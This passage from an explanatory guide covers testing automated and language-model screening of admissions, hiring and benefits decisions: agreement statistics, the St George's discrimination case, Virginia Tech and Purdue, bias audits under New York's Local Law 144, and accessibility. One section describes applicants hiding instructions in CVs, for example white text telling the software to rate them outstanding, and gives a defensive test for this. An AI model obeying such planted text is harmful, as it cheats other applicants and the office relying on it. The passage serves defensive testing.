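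Kappa also depends on the mix of files. The first program made no mistakes on the files that the reader scored 1 or 4. If the tester removes those files, the program's kappa falls from 0.94 to 0.60, even though it makes the same 12 errors. A vendor can therefore get a high kappa by testing on many applications that are obviously strong or hopeless.

In a widely cited rule, Williamson, Xi and Breyer of the test maker Educational Testing Service proposed in 2012 that the kappa between automated and human essay scores should be at least 0.70, and no more than 0.10 below the kappa between two human readers. The second requirement is more useful, since a kappa of 0.75 is poor if two readers reach 0.90. The rule does not cover errors at the cut-off, so an office should still count those separately.

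Some studies report correlation instead. *Comparing English Essay Scoring* compared human scores with those of two language models on 1,244 essays by non-native writers of English, and found a correlation of 0.58 for ChatGPT-4o. That correlation is modest, and newer models may well do better. Correlation does not measure how harshly or leniently a model marks, because a model that scored every essay exactly two points below the human reader would still have a perfect correlation.

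### When the test finds no errors

If the software makes no mistakes on 300 cases, its true error rate could still be about 1 percent, at 95 percent confidence. This estimate comes from the *rule of three*. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and setting this chance at 5 percent and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*. (A two-sided interval, like those used for the scholarship screen, would reach about 1.2 percent.) With a 1 percent error rate, an agency that decides 100,000 claims a year could make 1,000 mistakes annually.

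The number *n* has to count only the cases in which the error could have happened. Only a qualified applicant can be falsely rejected, so a claim about false rejections needs 300 qualified applicants. If a fifth of applicants are qualified, the office has to test about 1,500 files to find 300. The cases also need to be independent, which 300 payslips from one employer are not, because testing them is nearly the same as repeating one test 300 times.

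### St George's Hospital Medical School

In the late 1970s Geoffrey Franglen, who helped select students at St George's Hospital Medical School in London, wrote a program to do the first screening of applications. He wanted to save time and treat applicants more consistently. During a trial, selectors graded applications alongside the program, and their grades agreed with the program's 90 to 95 percent of the time. From 1982 the school used the program for all its initial screening.

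The program's decisions matched the selectors' because it reproduced their prejudices along with their other habits. It classified applicants as "Caucasian" or not, mainly by name and place of birth, and marked down women and people with non-European names. A non-European name could take 15 points off an applicant's score, according to Oscar Schwartz's 2019 history of the case in *IEEE Spectrum*. Two of the school's doctors warned about the program in 1986. The Commission for Racial Equality, then Britain's race discrimination watchdog, investigated and found the school guilty of discrimination. Stella Lowry and Gordon Macpherson reported in the *British Medical Journal* in 1988 that as many as 60 applicants a year may have missed an interview because of their sex or race.

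The program passed the test by the school's chosen standard, but closer agreement with past decisions would only have reproduced their discrimination more exactly. Readers who judged the same files with names, sex and birthplaces removed would have reached different decisions. Measured against those decisions, the program's errors would have affected mostly women and minority applicants.

The program stored its penalties as numbers, so investigators with access could read them. Testers of language models lack this advantage, because a model that had learned the same bias would contain no line that takes off 15 points for a name.

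### Whether the score is relevant

Personnel psychologists have studied for decades whether selection methods measure anything the job requires. Their main legal text in the United States is the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under the Guidelines, an employer can support a method with several kinds of evidence, two of which matter most for AI tools.

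*Content validity* means that the method is a representative sample of the work. A typing test for typists is the classic example, and asking a policy analyst to write a short briefing would also qualify. The Guidelines don't accept this kind of evidence for inferred traits such as intelligence, leadership or common sense. A vendor whose software rates "resilience" from a cover letter would therefore have to show that the rating is related to how people perform, not just that the job requires resilience.

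*Criterion validity* is evidence of that relationship, usually a correlation between scores and a measure of performance such as output or supervisors' ratings. The Guidelines ordinarily require statistical significance at the 5 percent level, which a correlation of 0.2 reaches with about 100 people. A correlation that weak accounts for only 4 percent of the variation in performance, so a test can meet this requirement and still predict performance poorly. Performance measures, such as clients' ratings of tutors, can also be poor indicators of good work.

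Criterion studies suffer from selective labels too, because employers have performance data only for the people they hired. Hired people tend to have similar scores, and this makes the correlation look weaker than it would be among all applicants. Psychologists correct for it with

*R* = *ru* / √(1 + *r*²(*u*² − 1)),

where *r* is the correlation among those hired and *u* is the spread of scores among all applicants divided by the spread among those hired. If *r* is 0.30 and *u* is 1.5, the corrected correlation is 0.43. The correction assumes that the employer selected people on this score and that the relationship has the same shape among the people it rejected, which nobody has observed. A vendor that quotes a corrected figure should therefore give the uncorrected one as well.

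The Guidelines also do not accept a product's reputation, its promotional literature or its sellers' testimonials as evidence of validity. Much of what vendors now publish about AI hiring tools would fall into one of these groups.

Private employers need validity evidence under the Guidelines mainly when a method selects some groups at much lower rates than others. The four-fifths rule is the usual rough test for this. In April 2025, Executive Order 14281 directed federal agencies to give low priority to cases about neutral practices with unequal effects, and to identify related rules for amendment or repeal. Rejected applicants can still sue under the civil rights statute, which the order could not repeal. But agencies can amend or withdraw the Guidelines, so an employer should check their current status before designing a study around them.

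The regulation 5 CFR 300.103 separately requires federal agencies to base each selection method on a job analysis, which identifies the duties of the post and the knowledge, skills and abilities it requires. Agencies must also show a rational relationship between the method and performance in the post, including that the method was professionally developed. Kupor confirms that these requirements apply even when an agency decides that its use of AI is not high-impact.

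In 2023, the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology, the field's American professional body, published guidance that applies the same standards to AI-based assessments as to any other selection test. Their scores should therefore predict relevant outcomes, stay consistent when someone retakes the assessment, and be fair. Developers should also document how they built and scored the assessment. This seems right, since an irrelevant score is just as bad for an applicant whether it comes from a formula or a neural network.

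These employment standards do not bind university admissions offices, but both kinds of evidence are useful there too. An admissions score can be based on a sample of academic work, or it can predict how well students will do. A benefits agency instead needs evidence that the output follows the legal rule on entitlement, which Robodebt's income averaging did not.

### Virginia Tech's AI reader

Applicants to Virginia Tech write four essays of up to 120 words each. Two people used to score every essay from 1 to 12, and a third stepped in if they differed by more than four points. Since the 2025–26 cycle, one person and one AI model have scored each essay, and a second person reads it if the scores differ by more than two points, according to Virginia Tech's *FAQs*.

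Most of the university's evidence for this arrangement is not public. Virginia Tech announced that its researchers had spent three years on the tool and had "rigorously tested" it for accuracy and fairness, but gave no figures. Juan Espinoza, who runs enrolment, said in an interview that the researchers had shown their models were "as effective as a real person", according to COWC's *Humans And AI Collaborate To Review College Admission Essays*. To judge that claim, an outsider would need to know how the researchers measured effectiveness and whether they tested the model on essays it had never seen.

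One relevant study has been published, *Using artificial intelligence to assess personal qualities in college admissions* (Lira, Gardner and colleagues, 2023). Louis Hickman, the psychologist who leads Virginia Tech's research team, worked on it. Research assistants and admissions officers rated 3,131 essays about applicants' activities and jobs for seven personal qualities, such as leadership. The researchers trained language models on these ratings, and the models reproduced them across demographic groups. The researchers then used the models to score a national sample of 309,594 applicants. Taken together, the scores improved predictions of who graduated within six years, a property called *incremental validity*.

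This design is much better than checking agreement alone, because it tests the scores against something that happened years later. It does not validate Virginia Tech's reader, though, because the essays were different and Virginia Tech designed its own questions to find students who fit its mission of service. Scores on those questions might or might not predict graduation.

Few results are available from the first cycle either. Espinoza said during the cycle that the tool had saved about 8,000 hours, according to Dnes.bg's *AI чете есета, подпомага за подбора на студенти в САЩ*. He had given the same figure as an estimate before the cycle began, so it was probably calculated rather than measured. At two minutes an essay, removing one reader from about 230,000 essays saves roughly 7,700 hours. Each essay that goes to a second person reduces the saving by two minutes, so sending a fifth of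 them would reduce it by about 1,500 hours. The university hasn't said how many essays went to a second person.

Espinoza presented the system as a case study at a conference for registrars and admissions officers in April 2026 (Espinoza and Pacheco, 2026, in *Admissions in the Age of AI*). The published session description contains no results. In October 2026, Virginia Tech reported a record 58,052 applications and a first-year class of 7,495. Its admissions news since the launch has not covered the AI reader's accuracy.

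The university describes the two-point limit as a safeguard for accuracy. The limit is stricter than the old one, but how well it works depends on the kind of errors the model makes. A model that gave every essay a 7 would be within two points of the human reader whenever the reader gave a score from 5 to 9. If most scores fall in that range, such a model would rarely trigger a second reading, although its kappa would be zero. Virginia Tech's model is surely better than that, but a high rate of agreement within two points doesn't show how much better.

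Even a good model can repeat errors that readers share. Training on past scores fits it to the average score readers give, which is less erratic than any one reader's score. Suppose each reader's scores vary around the average with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The difference between two readers then has a standard deviation of 2.1 points, while the difference between a reader and a model that predicts the average perfectly has a standard deviation of only 1.5. The model's scores would be closer to a reader's than another reader's scores would be, even on essays that readers as a group tend to misjudge. On those essays, the reader's and the model's scores are wrong in the same way, so nobody calls a second reader.

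Virginia Tech is unusually well placed to settle these questions because two people scored each essay under its old system. It could publish the kappa between two people next to the kappa between a person and the model, using essays from a cycle that it did not use to train the model. It could also have a second person read a random sample of the essays on which the person and the model agreed.

### Purdue's statements of purpose

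Purdue University in Indiana has published far more about its method than Virginia Tech, including the prompt and the full rubric. Its summer research programme for undergraduates received about 3,000 applications for 2026, which fixed rules, such as those on grades and statement length, cut to about 1,200. Aggarwal, Kobak and Howarter (2026), in *Using Large Language Models to Support High-Volume Application Review*, describe how OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then scored the remaining statements of purpose. It gave up to three points on each of six criteria and had to support each score with excerpts from the statement. The programme coordinator reviewed the results in order of total score, with the statements available, and chose the shortlist.

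The team also ran two other OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini, on the same statements. On average, the highest and lowest of the three scores differed by about two points or less for statements that GPT-5.2 scored at 13 or more, and by four points or more for those it scored below 10. A weak applicant's place in the queue could therefore depend heavily on which model the office used.

Aggarwal and colleagues suggest that weak statements leave more room for interpretation. This is plausible, but their comparison can't establish it. They grouped the statements by GPT-5.2's score and found GPT-4o more lenient on the weak ones. When the strictest model gives a low score, the other models' scores will tend to be higher, so the gap will look large. The 18-point maximum also limits how far apart the scores can be near the top of the scale. Human scores for a random sample of weak statements would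 show which model was closer to the staff's judgement.

Purdue has no such scores beyond a handful of examples. The coordinator scored about three statements each at a high, medium and low level, and the team adjusted the prompt until the model's scores matched hers. Because the model was tested on the same nine or so statements it had been given as examples, the match gives no estimate of its accuracy. Even nine correct scores on fresh statements would have been compatible with a true error rate of 28 percent. The team says that its comparison with human scores was informal and that it calculated no kappa. It plans a proper study with a panel of human readers. It also found that the examples had to be reviewed whenever the model changed.

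The paper also does not report running GPT-5.2 twice on the same statements. A full run cost $25 and took 4.6 hours overnight, so a repeat would have been one of the cheapest tests an admissions office could run.

The rubric raises a question of validity. An earlier version, written for human readers, used phrases such as "contagious enthusiasm", which were hard for the model to apply consistently. The team replaced these with observable criteria, such as whether the applicant mentions both an interest in science and a motivation to continue. This made the scores easier to check. But under the old rubric, readers were supposed to consider what an applicant's college offered, and a student at a small college could earn full marks for initiative with their own project. The new rubric gives full marks for seeking opportunities outside the home institution and makes no allowance for what the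 college offers. A student who can't afford to spend a summer elsewhere may now score lower, even if the model applies the rule consistently.

Applicants can also easily meet some of the new criteria without having the quality being assessed. For example, an applicant can earn all three points for understanding the programme by mentioning professional development and naming a Purdue department, and a chatbot can easily add both.

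### Extra tests for language models

A language model can give the same file different scores because it chooses words partly at random, and small differences can remain even when staff turn that randomness off. One repeat run gives a first impression, but five runs are better for finding files whose outcome changes. If 25 of the 500 scholarship files pass on some runs and fail on others, the university could send those 25 to the senior readers, filling a quarter of the 100 places the workload limit allows. Averaging the five scores would also reduce the random variation, but it would not correct a mistake the model makes every time.

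The wording of a prompt also affects scores. Wang, Hathcoat and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI and Human Judgment*, found that structured prompts, especially ones that told the model to check its own work, produced more consistent scores for students' essays on ethical reasoning. Huang and Wilson (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Automated Essay Scoring*, found that language models with well-designed prompts came close to the performance of older essay-scoring software, although both still differed from human scorers on essays by English language learners. Because prompts have this much effect, a careless edit can make scores worse. A tester should reword the instructions several ways without changing their meaning, change the order of the criteria and the documents, and count how many applicants move across the cut-off. If many do, the results depend too much on arbitrary choices of wording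 and order.

Applicants can also write instructions to the software. For example, a CV might tell it to rate the candidate as outstanding, using white text on a white background that the software reads but a person can't see. Nikkei Asia reported in July 2025 that researchers had hidden similar instructions in 17 academic papers, apparently to win praise from reviewers who used AI.

To test for this, the office can take 50 files that clearly don't qualify and make two copies of each. One copy gets a hidden instruction, and the other gets a harmless hidden sentence of the same length, so that any difference in the results comes from the instruction and not from the added text. Testers should try white text, tiny print, file properties and text inside images. If every attempt fails, the rule of three is little help in estimating the risk, because it assumes that future cases resemble the sample,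 while applicants will look for tricks the testers didn't try. Showing reviewers the text that the software received also helps. But hidden text isn't proof of cheating, since some documents contain invisible image descriptions for blind readers.

Invented evidence is easier to catch if the model has to quote the file, as Purdue's did. A simple program can then check whether each quotation appears in the original and count those that don't as errors. But a real quotation may still not support the score. For example, "I hope to apply to research programmes abroad" is weak evidence that someone has applied to one, so a person should read a sample of the quotations in context.

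To find omissions, the tester can add an important fact to 50 old files, such as a mention of a parent's death in a recommendation letter, and check whether each summary includes it. Even if all 50 do, the true omission rate could still be as high as 6 percent.

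## Testing for unequal results between groups

An office has to compare groups to catch a program like the one at St George's before it goes into use. An *outcome comparison* uses real applicants' results. A *paired test* changes one detail of a file, such as the name, to see whether the result changes. A *per-decision audit* runs a similar check on every live case and sends suspicious ones to a reviewer.

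| Test | Data needed | What it shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome comparison | Real applicants' results and group membership | How much less often one group gets through | The reason for the gap |
| Outcome comparison among qualified applicants | The same, plus a trusted judgement of who is qualified | Whether the tool wrongly rejects one group more often | Bias in that judgement |
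| Paired test | Old or invented files, with no record of anyone's group | Whether a particular detail changes the result | Any detail the tester didn't change |
| Per-decision audit | Live files, group membership and a way to run the tool again on altered copies | Which individuals to look at again | Any detail missing from the list of things to alter |

### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

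A group's *selection rate* is the share of its applicants who pass a stage. Its *impact ratio* is that rate divided by the selection rate of the group with the highest rate. Under the *four-fifths rule* in the Uniform Guidelines, US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) points out that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal employment discrimination law, has described the rule as "merely a rule of thumb".

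Suppose a hiring tool passes 60 of 200 men (30 percent) and 33 of 150 women (22 percent). The impact ratio is 0.73, which fails the rule. But with so few applicants, the gap could easily be chance. The usual check is

*z* = (*p*₁ − *p*₂) / √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂),

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two selection rates and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of applicants. If the tool favoured neither group, *z* would fall outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 only about one time in 20. Here it is about 1.7, so the gap is not statistically significant. If just three more women had passed, the ratio would have been 0.80.

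A larger employer uses a tool that passes 1,200 of 4,000 men (30 percent) and 810 of 3,000 women (27 percent). The ratio is 0.90, which is above four-fifths, but *z* is about 2.8, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. If women had passed at the same rate as men, 90 more of them would have passed, compared with 12 at the smaller employer.

It helps to report a range for the ratio. The 95 percent confidence interval is roughly 0.51 to 1.06 for the smaller employer and 0.83 to 0.97 for the larger one. The smaller employer's tool could be putting women at a large disadvantage or none, so the employer needs more data. The larger employer's tool puts women at a real but moderate disadvantage, and the employer should find out why.

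The ratio also depends on which outcome the tester counts. If a fraud check flags 2 percent of one group's claims for investigation and 4 percent of another's, the impact ratio for claims that go through unflagged is 0.98 (96 percent divided by 98 percent), although the second group's claims are twice as likely to be investigated. A benefits agency should therefore compare the rates of the harmful outcome.

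These calculations describe the software alone. Reviewers can widen or narrow the gap afterwards, as the recruiters at Jobindex did.

### Comparing equally qualified applicants

A low impact ratio doesn't show that the tool is making mistakes, because one group may have more qualified applicants than the other. A tester can look for *conditional parity*, meaning that equally qualified applicants have the same chance of passing whatever their group. Testers usually check this by comparing false rejection rates between groups.

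The scholarship specification allows a gap of at most 5 percentage points and requires at least 200 eligible files per group. About 40 percent of applicants are eligible, so testing two groups of equal size would take 1,000 labelled files, twice as many as the accuracy test. Even then, the result would be rough. If the software wrongly rejects about 5 percent of each group, the margin of error on the gap is about 4 points, so the true gap could be 6 points when the measured gap is 2. Reducing the margin to 2.5 points would take nearly 600 eligible files per group, and the university would have to label almost a whole year's applications to find them.

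Equal error rates can also produce unequal selection rates. Here a screen wrongly rejects 20 percent of qualified applicants and wrongly passes 10 percent of unqualified ones, whichever group they belong to:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qualified | 300 | 150 |
| Qualified applicants who pass | 240 | 120 |
| Unqualified applicants who pass | 70 | 85 |
| Selection rate | 31% | 20.5% |
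| Unqualified share of those who pass | 23% | 41% |

The screen has conditional parity, but its impact ratio is 0.66. A pass is also less reliable evidence of qualification in group B, where 41 percent of those who pass are unqualified. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2017 that if base rates differ, an imperfect screen can't have equal false rejection rates, equal false acceptance rates and equally reliable passes all at once.

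The office could raise the ratio to 0.8 by passing 43 more people from group B, but it would need a lower cut-off for that group, which would make the error rates unequal. The US Civil Rights Act of 1991 also forbids employers from using different cut-offs for different races or sexes. An employer could instead look for another selection method that predicts performance equally well and produces a smaller gap.

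The false rejection rate seems a better pass mark than the impact ratio, because it measures how often the tool turns away qualified people. But it depends on the labels in the old files. If the readers who labelled them undervalued group B, the software can copy their mistake without any effect on its measured error rates. The impact ratio doesn't use those labels, so an office should calculate both and treat a low impact ratio as a reason to re-examine the criteria, even when the error rates match. It should also repeat the tests on live cases, because a tool that was fair on old files may not be fair on new ones, as Amsterdam found when it piloted a welfare model it had already corrected for bias.

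### Changing a name and nothing else

Economists tested employers this way long before they tested software. In a study published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job adverts in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 invented résumés with randomly assigned names. Résumés with names common among white Americans received about 50 percent more callbacks than those with names common among Black Americans.

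Software makes the test easier, because the tester can submit the same file twice. Suppose an office runs 500 old applications under a man's name and again under a woman's. With the man's name 150 pass, and with the woman's name 138 pass. The impact ratio is 0.92, and the formula for separate groups gives a *z* of only 0.8. But each application serves as its own comparison, so the tester can ignore the files whose result stayed the same. If 18 files pass only with the man's name and 6 pass only with the woman's, then

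*z* = (18 − 6) / √(18 + 6) ≈ 2.4,

which is significant. A paired test can therefore find an effect that an outcome comparison of the same size would miss.

Some of those 24 results might have changed on a repeat run anyway, but random changes should be about equally common in each direction, and these were not. The tester should still run each version several times. Using many names is also sensible, since a single name can suggest someone's age or social class as well as their sex or race.

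Two studies of language models reached quite different results. In 2024, Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan of the University of Washington tested three models that match résumés to job descriptions, using more than 500 of each and 120 names. The models favoured names associated with white people in 85 percent of the statistical tests and women's names in only 11 percent. These figures count tests in which one group did significantly better, so they don't show how large the advantage was. In a 2025 study, Jiafu An and colleagues had five chat models score about 361,000 résumés with randomly assigned identities. The models scored women higher than comparable men but gave Black men lower scores. The researchers estimated that these differences would change a candidate's chance of being hired by about one to three percentage points.

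Women's names did badly in one study and well in the other. Vendors have since replaced most of the models involved, so an office needs test results for the version it intends to use.

Swapping the names on applications can miss many causes of unequal results. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) describes a tool, documented by the journalism professor Hilke Schellmann, that downgraded résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club". A tester who changed only first names would not have found this. A tool that removes names before scoring will pass every name test, even if it penalises a career break or a postcode. Changing names also wouldn't reveal whether Purdue's rubric disadvantages students who can't afford to travel.

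### Family income in simulated admissions

In *'Rich Dad, Poor Lad'*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2025) studied how language models treat applicants from richer and poorer families. They generated 30,000 applicant profiles, starting with a household income and adding test scores, grades, activities and other details in line with published statistics on real applicants. They then had four small open models decide whether to admit these applicants to 60 real American colleges, using 4.8 million prompts that asked only for a decision.

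The profiles differed in many ways at once, so this was not a strict paired test. The researchers used regression to estimate the effect of each detail among applicants in the same fifth for academic performance. Moving up one fifth in academic performance multiplied the odds of admission by 2.45 to 3.83. The models also favoured applicants eligible for a fee waiver, which colleges offer to students from low-income families. When the prompt left out the college's exact acceptance rate, their odds of admission were 1.86 to 5.87 times those of other applicants, depending on the model.

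When the prompt gave the exact rate, the odds ratio for Google's Gemma was 4.15. At that ratio, a fee waiver would raise an applicant's chance of admission from 10 percent to about 32 percent.

The prompt had a large influence on the results. At the least selective colleges in the study, Gemma admitted 74.2 percent of applicants when the prompt gave only a range for the acceptance rate and 33.3 percent when it gave the exact figure. Giving the exact figure also strengthened the preference for fee-waiver applicants in Gemma and Mistral but weakened it in Qwen. Llama rejected almost everybody until the researchers asked it to explain its decisions, and then its admission rates became plausible. In the regression by Nghiem and colleagues, fee waivers and first-generation status generally had smaller effects when the models had to explain their decisions, although they write in their abstract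 that asking for explanations amplified the preference for poorer applicants.

A college might want to give applicants credit for overcoming hardship, so this preference isn't necessarily a fault. But the college should decide how much credit to give, and it can't do that if the amount changes with a line in the prompt. An admissions office could measure the effect more directly by making two copies of 500 old files and stating in only one copy of each that the applicant qualified for a fee waiver.

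### Auditing each decision

Outcome comparisons and paired tests can show that a tool treats groups differently, but an office with 15,000 decisions still has to work out whose cases to look at again. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, proposes checking each decision in four steps:

1. Record the candidate's score.
2. Make a copy of the file and change the details that reveal group membership, such as sex and race, to those of the advantaged group.
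3. Score the copy and subtract its score from the original.
4. Flag the case if the two scores fall on different sides of the cut-off.

Barach tested the method on simulated hiring decisions, using real public records, none of them from job applicants. One dataset, Adult, consists of US census records, and a person "advanced" if the model predicted an income above $50,000. The other, COMPAS, covers criminal defendants in Florida. Barach trained the scoring models himself and gave them race as a direct input, along with sex in the census test. A commercial hiring tool would rarely have these inputs. Barach acknowledges that the figures would differ for a vendor's product.

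In the census test, 0.90 percent of 14,653 decisions, or about 130, were rejections that would have become acceptances if the group details had been changed. Reviewers who looked at the 5 percent of decisions with the largest score changes would have found 55 percent of these rejections. If they had chosen cases by group membership, they would have found only 6 percent. To find 80 percent, they would have had to review 34 percent of all decisions.

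These figures make the method look better in some ways and worse in others than it is. Barach defines the people harmed as those whom the software rejects on the original file but accepts on the copy. The office already has both results, so it could list all 130 or so without ranking anyone. But it can't tell from a flag whether these people were good candidates, which is the more important question.

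The explanations need checking too. For one rejected person in the study, the score rose 38 points on the altered copy, from 28.1 to 66.3, but the deductions listed for sex, age and race add up to only about 21.5. Barach calculates the explanations with a simplified version of the scoring model, so they could easily mislead a reviewer about what mattered.

Correcting every flagged decision would have raised the impact ratio for women from 0.078 to 0.449. The ratio would still have been far below 0.8 because education and working hours also differed between men and women. An audited tool is therefore not necessarily fair once a reviewer has dealt with all its flags.

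The method seems most useful as an extra source of cases for human review. It requires the office to know each applicant's group and to keep that information from the scoring tool. It would be much harder to apply to a CV or an essay, where almost any sentence can contain signs of the applicant's background.

### What New York City makes employers calculate

New York City has required bias audits of some hiring and promotion tools since July 2023. Under Local Law 144, private employers and city agencies can't use an *automated employment decision tool* unless an independent auditor has examined it within the past year and they have published a summary of the audit.

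According to AGORA's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* (2023), an unofficial copy of the rules, the auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios if the tool selects people. If the tool scores people, the auditor instead uses the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. The auditor does this for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, and reports the number of applicants whose group is unknown. The auditor may leave a group out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2 percent of the data.

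The median can be a poor cutoff for comparing groups. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 52 men and 48 women score above the median. The impact ratio is 0.92. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and 15 of them are men, the ratio for interviews is 0.33. The published audit would show 0.92, even though the employer interviewed three times as many men as women.

Auditors may also pool data from several employers. Suppose a lenient employer passes 80 of 100 men and 240 of 400 women, while a strict one passes 80 of 400 men and 15 of 100 women. The impact ratio for women is 0.75 at both employers. In the pooled data, 32 percent of men and 51 percent of women pass, so the tool appears to favour women.

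If there isn't enough real data, the auditor can use test data, for which the city has set no standards. Auditors used test data for about a sixth of the 44 audit reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected. At least one auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function, so the results showed nothing about the tool.

An auditor counts as independent if they have had no part in using, developing or distributing the tool, don't work for the employer or the vendor, and have no significant financial interest in either. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) says that the city doesn't approve auditors and that a vendor can commission the audit of its own product. The department also says the law doesn't require an employer to act on a bad result, although other discrimination laws still apply.

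### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues, some of whom work at the American Civil Liberties Union, found 116 audits in those 44 reports, covering July 2023 to November 2024. In 53 percent of the audits, at least one group had an impact ratio below 0.8. An audit can compare many groups, and small groups often have low ratios by chance, so this figure is less alarming than it may seem. In 54 percent, at least one ratio was above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest selection rate, as the rules require.

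Missing information was a bigger problem. In 83 percent of the audits, some applicants' sex or race was unknown. For example, if 40 of the 100 applicants known to belong to a group pass, and the most successful group passes at 50 percent, the ratio of the two rates is 0.80. But if another 50 applicants who didn't state their group all belonged to this one, the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.53 to 1.20, depending on how many of them passed.

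When the researchers applied this extreme assumption to the audits that disclosed the number of missing applicants, 70 percent of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. Under the milder assumption that people who withheld their details had the same mix of backgrounds as everyone else, the figure fell to 28 percent. The city doesn't let auditors guess applicants' missing race or sex from other data. This avoids a new source of error, but employers then need to persuade more applicants to provide these details.

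### Employers decide whether the law covers them

In an early study of compliance, *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students look for audits on the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about a tool. They did not conclude that the other employers had broken the law, because an employer without an audit might not use such a tool or might have decided that its tool isn't covered.

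A tool is covered only if the employer relies solely on its output, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers can therefore use identical software and have different duties. "You can sort of unilaterally opt out of it," the lawyer Reid Skibell told Law360. Fisher Phillips, a firm that advises employers, similarly says that employers can properly treat themselves as outside the law if managers play the predominant role.

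Employers also have a financial reason to avoid an audit. Wright and colleagues calculated a theoretical maximum penalty of $547,500 a year, while a discrimination case could cost far more, and a published audit might help someone bring one. The employers who do publish may well be those with the best results, which could help explain why nearly all the published ratios the researchers found were above 0.8.

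The New York State Comptroller examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and found it ineffective. Of the auditors' test calls to the city's 311 line, 75 percent never reached the responsible department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). One caller was told to complain to the employer, according to *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* by Timko and Schmidt, who work for DCI Consulting, a firm that carries out bias audits for employers. The department had reviewed 32 companies that had published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies.

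The city replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. It agreed to adopt 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better handling of complaints and closer review of audits. But it declined to investigate why it receives so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without them.

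This is a weak defence, since rejected applicants seldom know that software screened them, and most of those who called 311 might not have reached the right office. The reply also doesn't address the criticism that employers choose whether the law covers them. The city's published guidance comes closest to doing so, since it says that the law applies to screening at any stage. An employer that rejects people on a score alone therefore can't avoid the law by having managers choose among the remaining applicants.

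Enforcement may become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026) reports that the department has more money and staff under a new commissioner, and that algorithmic decisions are among its early priorities. A public register of audits, which Gerchick and colleagues recommend, would make missing audits easier to notice. The city could also require employers who believe they are exempt to write down why, as the EU AI Act requires of providers.

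### Can disabled applicants use the system?

Local Law 144 audits don't cover disability, and impact ratios would not work well for it because many applicants don't disclose a disability and different disabilities affect how people use a tool in different ways. A tool that is easy to use for someone with a hearing impairment may be impossible for someone who is blind, and a single average for all disabled applicants would hide that difference. Under the Americans with Disabilities Act, an employer can't use a test that screens out even one person because of a disability unless the test is job-related and necessary.

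An accessibility test starts with the application form. Automatic checkers can find some faults, such as buttons without labels, but they can't show whether a person can finish the application. The office should ask people who use screen readers, keyboard-only navigation, captions or voice control to complete the whole process, including any timed assessment and document uploads. They should also try to request an adjustment and record how long the reply takes. If one tester can't submit an application, the office should fix the problem before launch, even if all the others succeeded.

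The scoring needs a separate test. If software transcribes interviews, the tester can play it recordings of people who stammer or have other speech impairments and compare the transcripts with what the speakers said. For written applications, paired tests work well. In 2024, Kate Glazko and colleagues at the University of Washington gave GPT-4 two versions of a CV, one with extra achievements related to disability, such as a leadership award. The extra achievements should have helped, but GPT-4 ranked that version first in only a quarter of 60 trials. Telling the model to avoid prejudice against disabled people only partly fixed this, as it then ranked the stronger CV first in 37 of 60 trials.

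### The dispute over disparate impact

Under the legal doctrine of *disparate impact*, a practice can be discriminatory because of its effects, even if nobody intended them. The federal government has been abandoning this doctrine since an executive order in April 2025. In December 2025, the Justice Department issued a rule that ended disparate-impact liability for organisations that receive federal funding, according to the National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*. Most universities and state agencies receive such funding.

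According to the executive order, the doctrine treats any difference in outcomes as discrimination and pressures employers to balance their hiring by race. This objection has some merit, since the screen in the example of groups A and B would fail the four-fifths rule even with identical error rates for both groups. But an employer whose method fails the rule can still defend it by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity, unless another method would serve the same purpose with less discriminatory effect. Without the doctrine, a rejected applicant would have to prove intent to discriminate, which is very difficult when a model has learned thousands of small patterns that nobody chose.

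Several states have kept or strengthened the doctrine. New York wrote it into its human rights law in December 2025. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect or from using zip codes as a proxy for protected groups, according to the National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). Private lawsuits also continue under federal law. In one, a court has given preliminary approval for older applicants nationwide to sue together over Workday's screening software.

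California's rules on automated employment decisions, which took effect in October 2025, apply the state's discrimination law, including disparate impact, to software that helps make these decisions. Employers must keep the relevant records for four years. The rules don't require a bias audit, but a court can hold a lack of testing or a bad result against an employer. It can also consider how recent and thorough the tests were and what the employer did about the results.

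## Testing whether human reviewers catch the system's errors

Suppose software gets 50 of 1,000 cases wrong. Reviewers look at every case, catch 40 percent of the errors and wrongly overturn 2 percent of the correct outputs. They fix 20 errors, miss 30 and turn 19 of the 950 correct outputs into new mistakes. After 1,000 reviews, 49 errors remain, one fewer than the software made on its own.

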